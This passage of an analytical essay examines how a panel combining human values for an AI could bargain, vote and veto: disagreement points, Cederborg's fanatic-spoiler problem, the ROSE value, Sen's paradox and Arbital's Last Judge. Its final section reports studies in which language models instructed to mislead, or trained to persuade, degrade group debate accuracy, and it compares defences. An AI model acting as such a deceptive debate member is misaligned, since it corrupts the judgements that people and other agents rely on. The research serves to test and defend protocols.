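The choice of weights in the Nash formula matters a great deal for a panel. The marketplace uses equal weights, which Kaczmarek and colleagues consider an unimportant difference from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version. If the three camps bargain with equal weights from the random-dictator point, the solution is M for certain, because A's size no longer counts twice. But if A registers as five parties and B and C as one each, P's chance rises to about 30%. Weighting the parties by size removes the reward for splitting but brings back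 the double counting, unless the disagreement point is independent of size.

### Bargaining leaves no reason to be persuaded

All these methods divide the gains from cooperation between parties whose aims stay fixed. If B is right and A is wrong, that does not affect the formula's result. M gets the same score whether A's members have never heard the best argument against P or have studied it for a century.

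Bargaining can also make reflectors less willing to change their minds. Suppose the panel will bargain from the random-dictator point, with weights that depend on size, and one member of B starts to suspect that A is right. If she switches, A will have six members and B two. P's chance will rise from about 10% to 44%, and the compromise will become much worse for her former colleagues, so they have a reason to keep her away from A's arguments. A has a reason to win her over by any method that works.

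Even honestly reporting that it has come to like the compromise more can put a group at a disadvantage. If A's members decide after further thought that M is worth 90 to them and report this, the solution becomes M for certain. If they keep reporting 70, they retain their 10% chance of P and get about 91 by their new values, so they have a small incentive to hide what they have learned.

A panel could reduce these incentives by bargaining only after its members have stopped revising their views, and by reopening the deal if a new argument appears. But members who know they will bargain later will have that in mind while they deliberate. If disagreement were worth zero to every camp and one member switched from B, the result would still be M, so both camps would have less reason to fear or exploit a change of mind.

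## Choosing a disagreement point that does not reward threats or cruelty

Something has to happen if the reflectors never reach a deal, and whatever it is will rarely be worth the same to everyone. Designers have at least five candidates for this fallback:

- A random dictator. The panel draws one member by lot and does what she likes best. Every member then has some power, and nobody gains by lying about her favourite.
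- Each party's worst feasible outcome. The formula measures each camp's gains from the option it likes least, even if those options differ between camps. This doesn't depend on how large a camp is or how well it is doing now.
- Doing nothing. The AI doesn't act, and the world carries on without it. This is what people usually mean by "no deal", and nobody can make it more frightening by wanting something frightening.
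- The present state of affairs. The AI keeps things roughly as they are. People know what the present is like, but they would have to guess how a world without the AI's help would develop.
- Separate shares. Each party gets part of the resources and uses it as it likes, as in the moral marketplace. Even a small minority is sure of getting something.

Using each camp's worst outcome as the disagreement point could let anyone who can add options weaken a rival. Suppose someone gives the original panel another option, a disaster worth −100,000 to camp A and 0 to B and C. Nobody wants it, but A's gains are now measured from −100,000, so a few points more or less for A barely change the product of gains that the Nash solution maximizes. The solution moves from M for certain to 83% M and 17% Q, and A's expected value drops from 70 to 58.

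### What a lottery gives to people who want others to suffer

The random-dictator point has a similar flaw that took years to notice. Arbital suggests using something like Bostrom's parliament to combine people's extrapolated wishes, partly because it lets a small group concentrate its influence on what it cares about most. A minority strongly opposed to hurting animals could prevent it, since few people would gain much from hurting them. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Thomas Cederborg pointed out that the same rules help a minority that cares intensely about hurting people.

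Cederborg imagines a parliament in which delegates represent every human perfectly and vote once on what kind of AI to build. The delegates believe that proportional chances voting will decide the outcome. A tiny group of fanatics sincerely thinks that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment an AI can devise. The fanatics' delegates will vote for this punishment, because even a few votes seem to give it some chance of winning.

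The fanatics would trade the small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. The heretics' delegates fear the maximum so much that they would accept this trade too. They can stop the fanatics from voting for the maximum only by joining them in voting for the lesser punishment, so almost everyone votes for it and it wins.

The lesser punishment may still be horrific, because it only has to be much less bad than the worst thing a very capable AI could think of. In Cederborg's illustration, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ years. The worse the maximum punishment is, the more the heretics will accept to avoid it.

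If the lottery is fake, as in Bostrom's version, the heretics accept all this to avoid a danger that never existed. Majority rule would take away the fanatics' power, but Cederborg notes that it would also let any majority that votes together, however narrow, do whatever it liked to everyone else.

Yudkowsky agreed in a note added to Arbital in 2023. In his example, 1% of people sincerely want to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If Heaven is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0, choosing a dictator at random is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to the other 99%. They would do slightly better by giving the 1% the entire future in exchange for not being harmed. Yudkowsky considered this more than enough reason to avoid the random-dictator point. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, potentially including himself,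 wasn't smart enough to implement coherent extrapolated volition.

This calculation gives the most that the 1% could demand. How much they would get depends on how the parties divide the gains from agreeing, which we can work out for the panel of nine.

### A spoiler on the panel of nine

A spoiler is a party that sincerely wants outcomes that are terrible for others. Suppose the member of camp C has concluded that the other eight deserve to suffer, and that R, still her favourite, is now worth −100,000 to A and B. The panel also has a new option, L, a lighter punishment worth −50 to A and B and 95 to C. The other scores stay the same. The Nash solution then depends on the disagreement point:

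| Disagreement point | Worth to A | Worth to B | Worth to C | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | −11,056 | −11,078 | 11 | L |
| Each camp's worst outcome | −100,000 | −100,000 | 0 | L |
| Doing nothing, worth 0 to all | 0 | 0 | 0 | M |

Under the random-dictator point, C has a 1 in 9 chance of imposing R, so A and B each expect to lose about 11,000 points if talks fail. Choosing L instead of M gives A and B 120 fewer points each, which reduces their gains from agreeing by only about 1%, while C's gain rises by 72%. That outweighs A's and B's losses even though C has only a ninth of the total weight. L would win outright even if it were worth −450 to A and B.

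If doing nothing is the fallback, L would leave A and B worse off than no deal, so the formula rules it out.

C also gets more if the outcome she wants is worse for the others. The next table keeps her scores fixed and changes only how bad R is for A and B, with a random dictator as the fallback.

| Worth of R to A and B | Nash solution | Worth to A | Worth to B | Worth to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
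| 0 | 90% M, 10% P | 73.1 | 62.8 | 53.8 |
| −1,000 | M | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| −15,000 | 68% M, 32% L | 31 | 31 | 71 |
| −100,000 | L | −50 | −50 | 95 |

One reply to Cederborg's post argued that the problem comes from allowing unlimited utilities. If people's utilities have a lower bound, the maximum punishment may not be much worse than the lesser one, in which case the fanatics lose their advantage. Cederborg accepted the logic but doubted that the two punishments would be close for real people, because a clever AI could always devise something worse than a person can imagine.

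In the panel example, a cap that counted R as no worse than −1,000 would make M the solution, but it would also misrepresent A's preferences. It would imply that A would accept a 9% risk of R for a 91% chance of P, rather than take an outcome worth 0. With R at −100,000, A would accept a risk of at most about 0.1%.

The problem doesn't depend on extreme torture. Cederborg describes a man who wants everyone else punished but would give up that demand in exchange for a bonus that hurts nobody, such as extra influence over distant galaxies. His bonus grows with the severity of the punishment he wants.

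Designers may find it hard to recognize spoilers and keep them off the panel. In another of Cederborg's examples, Todd and Jeff both campaign against animal suffering. Todd opposes all suffering. Jeff assumes that everyone would agree with him if they knew the facts, and when he learns that many people wouldn't, he decides that they deserve punishment. Before then, nobody can tell the two apart in a political conversation. Members of a panel of idealized reflectors are given the facts and plenty of time, so Jeff could learn there that many informed people still disagree with him, and become a spoiler.

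In 2024 Cederborg explained why this feature did less harm in the parliament's original setting. Few moral theories that someone finds plausible require harming other theories, but among billions of people, some will want to hurt others. A carefully chosen panel of nine is less likely to include such a person, but one is enough to cause the problem.

### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

Unlike a spoiler, someone who makes a tactical threat would rather not carry it out. She would have no reason to choose the harmful outcome if nobody could respond to her, while a spoiler would choose it anyway. A firm policy of ignoring threats can therefore discourage tactical ones, but it won't stop a spoiler from wanting to hurt people.

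The delegates in a moral parliament are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they never blackmail one another. But a panel would have to enforce that rule, and blackmail is hard to define. We might define it as threatening to do something you otherwise wouldn't, because the other side would hate it. If B says it will vote for Q unless A supports M, that is ordinary bargaining, because B prefers Q anyway. Making the same threat with R is blackmail, because B would vote for R only because A hates it. But B could claim to have come to admire R, and the software would have to determine whether that was true.

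It can also be unclear what someone would otherwise have done. Suppose a member who knows something useful demands a concession before sharing it. She is making an offer if she had no duty to share it and a threat if she did. A ban on threats does not protect against members who come to hate others sincerely, even if they do so because hatred benefits them.

Nash published a model in 1953 that shows how much tactical threats can achieve. Each party first commits to what it will do if talks fail, and these threats determine the disagreement point. Suppose Bob controls a dam above Alice's farm, and the two can pay each other:

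| What Bob does | Worth to Bob | Worth to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the dam for electricity | $30 | $10 |
| Times the water for Alice's crops | $20 | $60 |
| Floods the farm | $20 | −$100 |

Bob would never flood the farm for its own sake, because he does better by generating electricity. But in Nash's model, he should threaten to flood it. The best joint outcome is worth $80 in total and the flood −$80, so agreeing creates a surplus of $160. Each gets half of this on top of their flood payoff, which leaves Bob with $100 and Alice with −$20. Under the agreement, Bob times the water for her crops and she pays him $80. If a flood would cost her $200 instead of $100, he would end up with $150.

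This happens because Bob chooses the threat that maximizes his own payoff minus Alice's. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* describes the same problem in larger groups, where everyone's payoff depends on imaginary contests between coalitions, each trying to maximize its own total payoff minus its opponents'.

The ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value, a solution proposed in 2022, was designed to avoid rewarding such threats. In the dam example, Bob can get $30 by doing what is best for himself, so Alice only has to make cooperating worth that much to him. She pays him $10 to time the water for her crops. Bob ends up with $30 and Alice with $50, no matter how badly he could flood her farm.

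When both parties have choices to make, the ROSE value is the average of two imagined negotiations, each with a different party moving first. The first mover expects the other to respond in its own interest, without counter-threats. It claims as much as it can while giving the other just enough to cooperate, and the other gets the rest of the best joint total. The proposal includes a proof that the result doesn't change if everyone gains a button that destroys other people's utility, provided that pressing it doesn't lower the presser's own utility and it works equally well whatever else the players do.

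Under the ROSE value, Bob can still gain from a device that ruins Alice's crops only when she does something he dislikes, though his reward depends on how much he benefits from her giving way, not on how much he can hurt her. Problems without money may also have several ROSE solutions, so the parties might have to bargain over which one to use.

The ROSE value doesn't neutralize spoilers. Suppose Bob truly enjoys floods, so that flooding the farm is worth $90 to him. Alice must then pay him $70 to cooperate, which leaves her with −$10. However, when two parties bargain without money, the disagreement point limits what either can demand, because neither has to accept anything worse than it. A panel using the ROSE value would therefore still need a safe disagreement point.

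Another approach is to make failed negotiations less harmful. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, proposes that parties reduce the harm from conflict but commit to bargaining as if that harm were unchanged. Alice and Bob could agree that if their talks fail, he will flood one field instead of the whole farm. Alice then loses less if the talks fail, and Bob still gets the same payment if they succeed. A spoiler would reject such an agreement because she wants the harm itself.

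### Ignoring wishes to hurt people

Cederborg's remedy keeps the voting rule but changes which preferences the AI counts. The AI counts a preference about a person only if the preference expresses concern for that person's well-being or that person approves of counting it.

On the panel of nine, this rule blocks C's wish for R because the wish is about the members of A and B, doesn't express concern for them, and doesn't have their approval. C can no longer use R as a fallback, so the others have no reason to accept L. The rule doesn't let A reject everything it dislikes, as a general right to block outcomes would. Cederborg argues that this is why the rule is consistent, since everyone can control which wishes about them the AI counts, but people can't all control every outcome they care about.

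The rule is less clear in ordinary cases. Sarah, the egalitarian in Adler's example, wants higher taxes for the sake of equality. If her wish is about the people who would pay, and they object, the AI may have to ignore it. Similarly, a murderer could refuse to let the AI count other people's wish to lock him up. We could say that this wish is about protecting potential victims, but then someone has to decide whom each preference is about.

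Well-being is another difficulty, because a fanatic might sincerely believe that suffering purifies a heretic's soul. Cederborg says that essentially any common-sense reading of the rule would still solve the problem. That seems right for torture, but reflectors may reach unusual conclusions about what is good for people, and the designers convened the panel partly because they didn't fully trust common sense.

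The software would also have to separate C's wish to punish from her other motives. L is worth 95 points to her, but perhaps only 30 of those are unrelated to punishment, and she has a strong incentive to claim that all 95 are. The rule protects the people whose wishes the AI combines, but it isn't clear that it would stop someone who wants the AI to create new minds and make them suffer. Cederborg presents this kind of influence as necessary for a safe design but far from sufficient.

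A commenter on the 2023 post suggested two other constraints. People could have all knowledge of themselves deleted from other people's minds, and no outcome could include anyone who didn't consent to being there. Cederborg replied that this would prevent some bad outcomes but wouldn't satisfy his fanatics, who think it would be wrong for any AI to let heretics go unpunished. They would still think so after forgetting who the heretics were.

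*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) extends Cederborg's argument to any AI that does what a group wants, on the grounds that individuals in such a group have no real influence over which wishes about them the AI adopts. In the discussion that followed, Seth Herd agreed that people should analyse possible goals for an AI well before using them, but he thought they should analyse different ones, because developers were much more likely to build an AI that follows instructions. Cederborg answered that this might only postpone the problem, because Arbital's plan starts with a more limited AI and turns to coherent extrapolated volition later.

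### Separate shares and the present

Giving each party its own share is safe only if nobody can use their share to harm others. Separate shares prevent anyone from winning control of everything, as someone could in the lottery. But if C may use her ninth of the resources to hurt people, and the harm is proportional to what she spends, A and B expect to lose as much as they would from a 1 in 9 chance of R.

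*The ELYSIUM Proposal*, a 2024 plan by the writer Roko, includes such a restriction. Each person gets a separate utopia designed by an AI advocate, and baseline rules forbid unwanted torture and using a utopia as a weapon. Cederborg objected that some advocates would be very capable AIs with a reason to get around those rules. For example, to punish a man, an advocate could create a variant of him who feels morally obliged to exist and consents to existing, but whose own mind makes him miserable. The original man would be horrified, even though no one had tortured the variant.

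Roko replied that other AIs could police the rules, and that advocates needn't know about people outside their own utopias. He also suggested letting anyone stop a computation elsewhere by destroying an equal amount of their own resources. Cederborg pointed out that a 55% majority could then wipe out everyone else's share. If everyone had an equal share, the majority would destroy 45% of all resources to cancel the minority's 45%, and keep the remaining 10%. People who need few resources would lose almost nothing by doing this.

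Doing nothing is safer against spoilers, but it favours people who are already doing well, because they lose less if the group fails to agree. If doing nothing is worth 60 to A and 0 to B and C in the original panel, with no punishments on the list, the Nash solution changes from M to a mix of about 59% M and 41% P. That mix is worth 82 to A, 41 to B and 36 to C.

Desperation also lowers a group's share. If doing nothing is worth 0 to A and C but −1,000 to B, because B's members are starving, the solution is about 61% M and 39% P. B gets 43 instead of the 70 it would have got if it weren't starving. It gets less because it has more to fear from failure, just as A and B got less when they feared R. The problem is even clearer when the disagreement point is the present state of affairs. If ancient Greeks had set up such a panel, slavery would have continued until the slaveholders agreed to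 a deal that left them no worse off.

Designers could instead use an imaginary fallback in which everyone has an equal share and nobody may harm anyone else. This would stop A from gaining from its current advantages and C from gaining from cruelty. But another participant in the 2025 discussion objected that any method of combining thousands of people's values requires value-laden choices about how to resolve disagreements, so the result will partly reflect the values of whoever makes them. To use this fallback, the designers would have to define "equal share" and "harm" before the reflectors had considered either question.

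## Veto rights

Under the Nash solution, no camp has to accept less than it would get if the talks failed. Voting gives no such guarantee, because a majority can impose an outcome that everyone else dreads. Designers can protect the losers by giving somebody the right to refuse, and they have four main ways of doing so:

| Who can refuse | What this protects | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
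| Any reflector, on any decision | Every member, even a minority of one | Rejecting a good compromise to extract a better deal |
| A large enough minority, because decisions need a supermajority | Groups above a certain size | Blocking changes that would end the group's own advantages |
| Each reflector, but only within a personal domain | A person's own mind and private life | Claiming that other people's affairs fall within the domain |
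| An outside body, which can accept or reject the panel's result but not edit it | Everyone, if the whole panel goes wrong | Rejecting results until a favourite turns up |

### When any member can block any decision

Suppose every member of the panel of nine can block any decision, and the AI does nothing if the panel doesn't decide. If doing nothing is worth 0 to every camp, the compromise M can pass unanimously, because everyone gains from it. P probably won't pass, because it gives B and C nothing and they may get M if they block it.

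Now suppose A's members are already comfortable, so doing nothing is worth 75 to them. M is worth only 70 to them, so they will block it, even though it would raise B from 0 to 70 and C from 0 to 60. To win A's consent, the others would have to offer at least a 1 in 6 chance of P, with M otherwise. That lottery is worth 75 to A, 58 to B and 50 to C. A veto therefore favours whoever is content with the present, as bargaining does when the disagreement point is doing nothing.

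When A blocks M, B and C also have to live with an outcome they never agreed to. Rae argues in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* that neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible, and that people seem unable to escape one another's authority.

Even when everyone would gain from M, a member can hold out for more. The member of C could refuse M and demand a coin toss between M and R, which is worth 80 to her and 35 to A and B. A and B would still do better than with no decision, so if they believe her threat, she can ask for even more. But she loses 60 points if they refuse, and the panel gets nothing if two members make incompatible demands. Unanimity therefore tempts members to hold out as well as to exaggerate evidence.

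### The case for near-unanimity

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock examined this problem in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), a book about how a rational person would choose voting rules. They distinguished external costs, which a person suffers because of other people's actions, from decision-making costs, which come from taking part in the decision.

The chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* argues that only unanimity reduces external costs to zero, because anyone a decision would harm can refuse to agree until the others compensate them. In its example, a factory's smoke bothers the neighbours. If clean air is worth more to them than a filter would cost, they can pay for the filter and everyone will agree to install it. A rational person would therefore always choose unanimity if reaching agreement cost nothing.

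But agreement is hard to reach, and the next chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, explains why it gets so much harder as a rule approaches unanimity. When a deal needs everyone's consent, each person's consent is worth the whole gain from the deal, so everyone has a reason to hide how much they want it. In a larger group, each person also feels less responsible if the deal fails and is less willing to make concessions.

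Allowing even a few people to be outvoted weakens this incentive. Buchanan and Tullock describe towns where a landowner who wants an exception to the zoning rules needs the consent of 80% of the neighbouring owners. A neighbour who rejects a fair payment may end up with nothing, because too few others also refuse. If the rule required everyone's consent, the same neighbour could try to claim the landowner's entire gain.

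On the panel of nine, requiring eight votes would have a similar effect. The member of C could no longer demand concessions in exchange for passing M, because A and B could pass it without her. Any two members could still block P. If the rule required seven votes, blocking would take three members, which is the size of camp B. But none of these rules helps when A prefers the present, because A's five members can block M under any of them.

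Buchanan and Tullock object to bargaining mainly because it wastes time and effort, and they expect rational parties to reach an efficient deal eventually. This objection is weaker for a panel of reflectors, who have plenty of time and so can use a stricter rule than a town can. However, the most stubborn member may still get the best terms.

The argument for less than unanimity also assumes a long series of decisions. People accept losing some votes because they expect to win others and don't know in advance which ones. Members of a panel that makes one irreversible decision can't expect to make up for a loss later. They might still accept an eight-vote rule before they start reflecting, when none of them knows who will be the lone dissenter.

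Buchanan and Tullock also point out that people bargain less fiercely when they trade in small steps, because each step leaves less to fight over. This discourages hold-outs, but it makes it harder to trade concessions across issues. In an example from bargaining theory, Jenny found her best compromise only by settling two questions together.

They are least optimistic about deeply divided groups. Members of such groups fear one another too much to accept anything less than near-unanimity, but their differences make it very hard to reach. They propose that these groups decide fewer things collectively. A panel whose camps differ in their final values is such a group, so it may do better to give the AI a short list of shared aims than a complete plan for the future.

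### Personal domains and the liberal paradox

In a group of nine, a rule requiring eight votes would let eight members erase the ninth member's memories. Designers could prevent this by giving each reflector a veto over changes to her own mind, while leaving other matters to the group. Cederborg's rule about preferences concerning other people protects individuals in a similar way.

Somebody has to draw the boundaries of these domains. Yudkowsky considered an AI that follows each individual's extrapolated wishes separately, but rejected it as a starting point because the step would be irreversible. A group can grant individual rights later, but a system of purely individual rights gives nobody the authority to correct the ground rules. In his example, an AI that followed only an infant's own wishes might turn it into a strange kind of super-infant, because nothing in a baby's mind aims at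 becoming an adult. He expected future people to want a bill of rights, but guessed that at least three of any ten rights written in advance would be wrong.

Personal domains can also conflict with what everyone wants. The economist Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that if people may have any preferences, no rule can always respect both unanimous preferences and a minimal form of individual liberty. Minimal liberty means that at least two people each get their way on at least one pair of options that differ only in a private matter, such as the colour of their own walls.

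The standard example involves two people and a pornographic book. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would like to read it, but would like it even more if Prude had to read it.

| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

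Prude decides whether he reads the book, and he would rather not, so "nobody reads it" must rank above "Prude reads it". Lewd decides whether he reads it, and he wants to, so "Lewd reads it" must rank above "nobody reads it". But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so it must rank higher. These three rankings form a cycle, so every option ranks below another one.

In a leading reply, which Mezzetti quotes, the philosopher Robert Nozick argues that rights don't rank outcomes. People first exercise their rights, which rules out some outcomes, and the group then chooses among the rest. Prude declines the book and Lewd reads it, so the group has nothing left to decide. This removes the contradiction by giving rights priority, but both men still prefer another outcome to the one they get. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal: Reply*, Sen observed that two other critics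 disputed the definition of liberalism, not the theorem. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung later proved that the conflict can also arise when people understand the same events differently.

Prude and Lewd could escape their bad outcome by making a deal. In *Lewd and Prude*, the philosopher John Holbo (2009) sees nothing illiberal in an agreement that only Prude will read the book. One commenter replied that somebody would have to enforce the agreement, perhaps by punishing Lewd for picking up a copy the following week, and that a liberal state should refuse to enforce some contracts. Holbo accepted that the state could rule out extreme contracts, such as agreements to sell oneself into slavery.

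A panel's software could easily enforce such deals, which makes it more important to choose which ones to permit. If reflectors may trade away any right, a desperate member might sell her veto over changes to her own mind, and the other members would have a reason to make her desperate. It seems safer to let members trade votes and resources but not the rights that protect their ability to reflect.

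### An outside body that can only say yes or no

The vetoes described so far belong to the reflectors, so they don't help if the whole panel reaches a terrible conclusion. Yudkowsky therefore suggested that the programmers might appoint a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at the predicted outcome and either let the AI proceed or stop it, but couldn't request changes.

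A judge who can veto the panel's conclusions could easily reject moral progress. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. Any good future will probably contain something that horrifies us, so horror alone doesn't show that the panel went wrong.

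An off switch that can be used repeatedly also lets its owner steer the outcome. Someone who can choose among three candidate outcomes has log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice. Someone with 16 candidates has 4 bits. Yudkowsky would allow roughly three attempts, but thought that even one failure should make the designers rethink their whole strategy before trying again. A judge can reject a bad aim but can't supply a good one, and Cederborg says in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* that having a judge doesn't make it less urgent to work out what the AI should aim for.

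Arbital describes a more elaborate check, meant for the possibility that most of humanity turns out to be selfish even on reflection. Suppose 90% of extrapolated people would support a world in which they have rights but may create artificial people and hurt them. The contributors, meaning the people who built or funded the AI, might belong to the 10% who find this appalling. The check would work as follows:

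1. The AI extrapolates the wishes of everyone on Earth, as though nobody were going to check the result.
2. It then extrapolates the wishes of the contributors, weighted by how much each contributed. They vote yes or no on the result from step 1 and can't amend it.
3. If they vote yes, the AI carries out everyone's wishes.
4. If they vote no, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would act alone and without concern for others.
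5. The contributors vote on this fallback, and the AI carries it out if they approve.
6. If they reject the fallback too, the AI shuts down safely. People then rethink the project or follow a plan they agreed on beforehand.

Arbital justifies step 4 as poetic justice. If someone objects that the contributors are excluding these parts unilaterally, the contributors can answer that these parts would have done the same to them.

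The filter is less precise than it sounds. On the panel of nine, it would probably remove the spoiler's wish to punish the others. It might not remove the zealot's wish to force everyone into one religion, because the zealot is concerned for other people's welfare. Camp A would choose P if it had sole power, and the designers would have to decide whether this shows a lack of concern for B and C or just a different view of what is right.

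### Removing thoughts about the check

At each stage, the AI also deletes certain strategic thoughts, for two separate reasons.

The extrapolation of everyone's wishes leaves out any worry about the contributors' vote. Otherwise, people who know about the vote could adapt to it in advance. Suppose the majority's favourite plan is worth 30 to the contributors, who reject anything below 50. A majority that expected this would offer a plan worth 50 to them. The contributors would then have changed the result without casting a vote, even though their veto was meant only to stop a plan, not to shape it.

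In Arbital's proposal, the AI extrapolates the contributors without the thought that a later stage might suit them better. This is meant to make them judge only whether the plan is too horrible to allow, not whether they could do better. Suppose they value everyone's plan at 60 and the fallback at 80. If they were strategic, they would reject a tolerable plan to get the fallback.

It isn't clear that anyone can make this judgement without comparing alternatives. Losing a leg is horrible compared with walking home unharmed, but not compared with dying. The contributors could compare every plan with one fixed alternative, such as a world in which nobody builds the AI. This would make the judgement coherent, but the fixed alternative would act as a disagreement point, and contributors with comfortable lives would reject more plans.

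Strategic thoughts are also hard to separate from moral ones. Someone who thinks "the contributors will veto this" may then ask whether the contributors have a point, or whether anyone should have such a veto. Expecting to answer to other people can make us fairer as well as more cunning. The deletion also fits poorly with the aim of finding out what people would want if they knew more, since the check is among the things they would know about.

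Deleting a thought from a reflector's mind is tampering, as it would be with the moral parliament's fake lottery, although deleting it from a prediction of what people would want may harm nobody. A panel could instead publish a short list of grounds for rejection, such as mass torture or the permanent loss of the ability to correct mistakes. Its members would adapt to the list, but it does no harm if they avoid mass torture for strategic reasons. Adaptation is dangerous mainly when the outside body can reject a plan for any reason.

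### How much power the contributors get

The contributors can't write the plan, but the Arbital article argues that fairness doesn't oblige people to run a machine they would regret having built. A commenter on the article gave a practical reason for giving contributors some influence. If every living person counts equally, almost every researcher, investor and regulator loses most of their current power, so they may refuse to cooperate. The commenter thought that a scheme meant to prevent conflict should give each person enough influence to make cooperating worthwhile.

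Still, the scheme gives the contributors more than an ordinary veto. Their no vote makes the AI remove parts of other people's values, but the contributors don't go through the same filter before they vote. They can also choose among three results: everyone's plan, the fallback or a shutdown. If strategic thoughts survive the deletion, this choice gives them 1.6 bits of influence, the same as Yudkowsky's three attempts, and a new project after the shutdown would add more.

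Another problem with weighting votes by contribution is that one donor could hold the veto alone, for example with 60% of the weight under simple majority rule. Arbital does not specify whether a contribution means work done, work expected, or the share of what someone could have given. The last option would favour a poor volunteer over a rich donor who gave a little.

Yudkowsky was warier of such filters in his 2004 essay. He discussed a similar case, in which 80% of people are selfish, and warned that designers who adjust the process until it gives the right answer might as well abandon it. A panel could reduce the contributors' power by giving the veto to people who neither built the AI nor sat on the panel, and by requiring most of them to agree that a result meets one of the published grounds for a veto.

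### Acting only where wishes cohere

Yudkowsky's original rule was that the AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere. This works as a softer veto that no individual holds. Opposing wishes reduce coherence more easily than supporting wishes build it, so enough strong opposition stops the AI without anyone casting a vote.

The AI would also become more cautious about acting as it extrapolated further from people's present selves. Suppose our distant future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake on that basis, but should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

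This protects people from schemes that only a few of them want. On the panel, eight members would strongly oppose the spoiler's wish for R, so it would fail. But like other vetoes, it favours the status quo. Suppose 60% of people mildly want to ban cruelty to artificial minds, while 10% passionately want to keep it legal. If the minority cancels out the majority, the AI does nothing and the cruelty continues.

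Yudkowsky noticed a related problem before finishing the essay. If changing the AI's rules also requires broad agreement, people may never be able to replace the programmers' first attempt. A rule that requires compromise is especially hard to remove, because people would have to compromise on removing it. Yudkowsky therefore wanted to let a sufficiently strong win rewrite the starting rules entirely, and came to see the rules about coherence as something people might adopt later.

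Yudkowsky expected some agreement to emerge, partly because hatreds between rival groups tend to cancel out, while goodwill towards everyone adds up. If little cohered anyway, he would let the AI try extrapolating to different distances and in one alternative order, with a Last Judge to check the result. If that also failed, the AI would stop rather than force an answer, having found that humanity doesn't want anything in the relevant sense.

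Arbital treats such a result with more suspicion. If the AI can't even find a shared wish not to be killed by a runaway machine, its designers have probably extrapolated people badly and should rethink the method. But they shouldn't try a dozen versions until one passes, because that version would probably be the first whose flaws were all hidden.

Disagreement also needn't stop the AI from helping. If two people want different juices but can only be given the same kind, Arbital suggests choosing one that one of them likes and the other can tolerate, and tossing a coin to decide who gets their way. For the panel of nine, M is such a compromise as long as doing nothing is worth less than 70 to A. If doing nothing is worth more than that, A's wishes no longer cohere with everyone else's on M, and the AI would leave B and C with whatever they already have.

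## Testing a protocol before relying on it

A panel's designers need to find any mistakes in its rules before an AI acts on the panel's decision. They can run the protocol with ordinary people or language models in place of the reflectors, change one thing at a time and check whether the result changes.

| What the designers change | What they measure | A bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the speaking order | How often the decision changes | Whoever speaks first tends to win |
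| Add a copy of one member | How many others change their minds | Members give way to an argument they had already heard, because two people now make it |
| Register one camp as several parties | The decision | The camp gets more of what it wants |
| Swap who argues for which side | Which side wins, and who argued for it | The same speaker wins from both sides |
| Rerun the discussion from the same starting states | How often the runs agree | The decision varies for no reason anyone can find |
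| Add a member instructed to mislead | Accuracy on factual questions, or the shift in the verdict | One member moves the whole group |
| Collect judgements in public and in private | The gap between them | Members publicly support a conclusion they privately reject |

The reruns should come first, because they show how much the result varies by chance. If a panel picks M in only 80% of identical runs, one different result after reversing the speaking order is little evidence that the order matters. It also takes many runs to show that a panel is stable. A panel that departs from its usual answer a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of giving that answer ten times in a row. The designers should decide beforehand how to combine the runs, so that nobody can choose the result they prefer.

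Some of these tests would have caught flaws described earlier. Reversing the order exposed GPT-4.1's habit of following the first speaker in the experiments by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, and splitting camp A into five parties raised P's chances when every party had equal weight in the bargaining. Adding a copy of a member needs more care, because a second copy of someone in camp B would turn a 5–4 majority for P over M into a tie, as would any extra vote for M. The designers should look at how many members change their minds before the vote when the copy is added.

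### Adding a dishonest member

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, had groups of three language models answer hard mathematics problems, read one another's answers and revise their own over five rounds. They compared three groups:

| Group | Final accuracy of the honest members |
|---|---|
| Three copies of Llama 3.1 70B | 42% |
| Two copies and an honest model from another family | 71% |
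| Two copies and the same outside model, instructed to mislead | 22% |

Designers may not know whether an outsider is honest. Here, an honest outsider raises accuracy by 29 percentage points and a dishonest one lowers it by 20, so adding an outsider raises expected accuracy if the chance of dishonesty is below 29/49, or 59%. Nilayam and colleagues do a similar calculation with the share of changed answers that end up wrong, and get a break-even point of about 98%. That seems too optimistic, because 89% of the changes in the group of three copies were already for the worse, so a dishonest member could hardly raise that share.

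They also tested groups that already contained a misleading copy of the same model. For problems that every honest member first answered correctly, they counted how often at least one honest member ended up with a wrong answer. This happened 14% of the time when all three copies were honest and 31% when one was misleading. Replacing one of the two honest copies with an honest outsider reduced the 31% to 6%. The outsider's own answers counted towards this figure, so part of the improvement may be due to the outsider being harder to fool.

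A member trained to persuade can do more damage. In *Persuasion from Within* (2026), one such insider cut the accuracy of the group's majority answer from 69% to 26%. The experiment then compared several defences:

| Defence | Accuracy of the honest members with the insider present |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Three different filters on incoming messages | 32%, 37% and 46% |
| Training against an earlier version of the insider | 69% |

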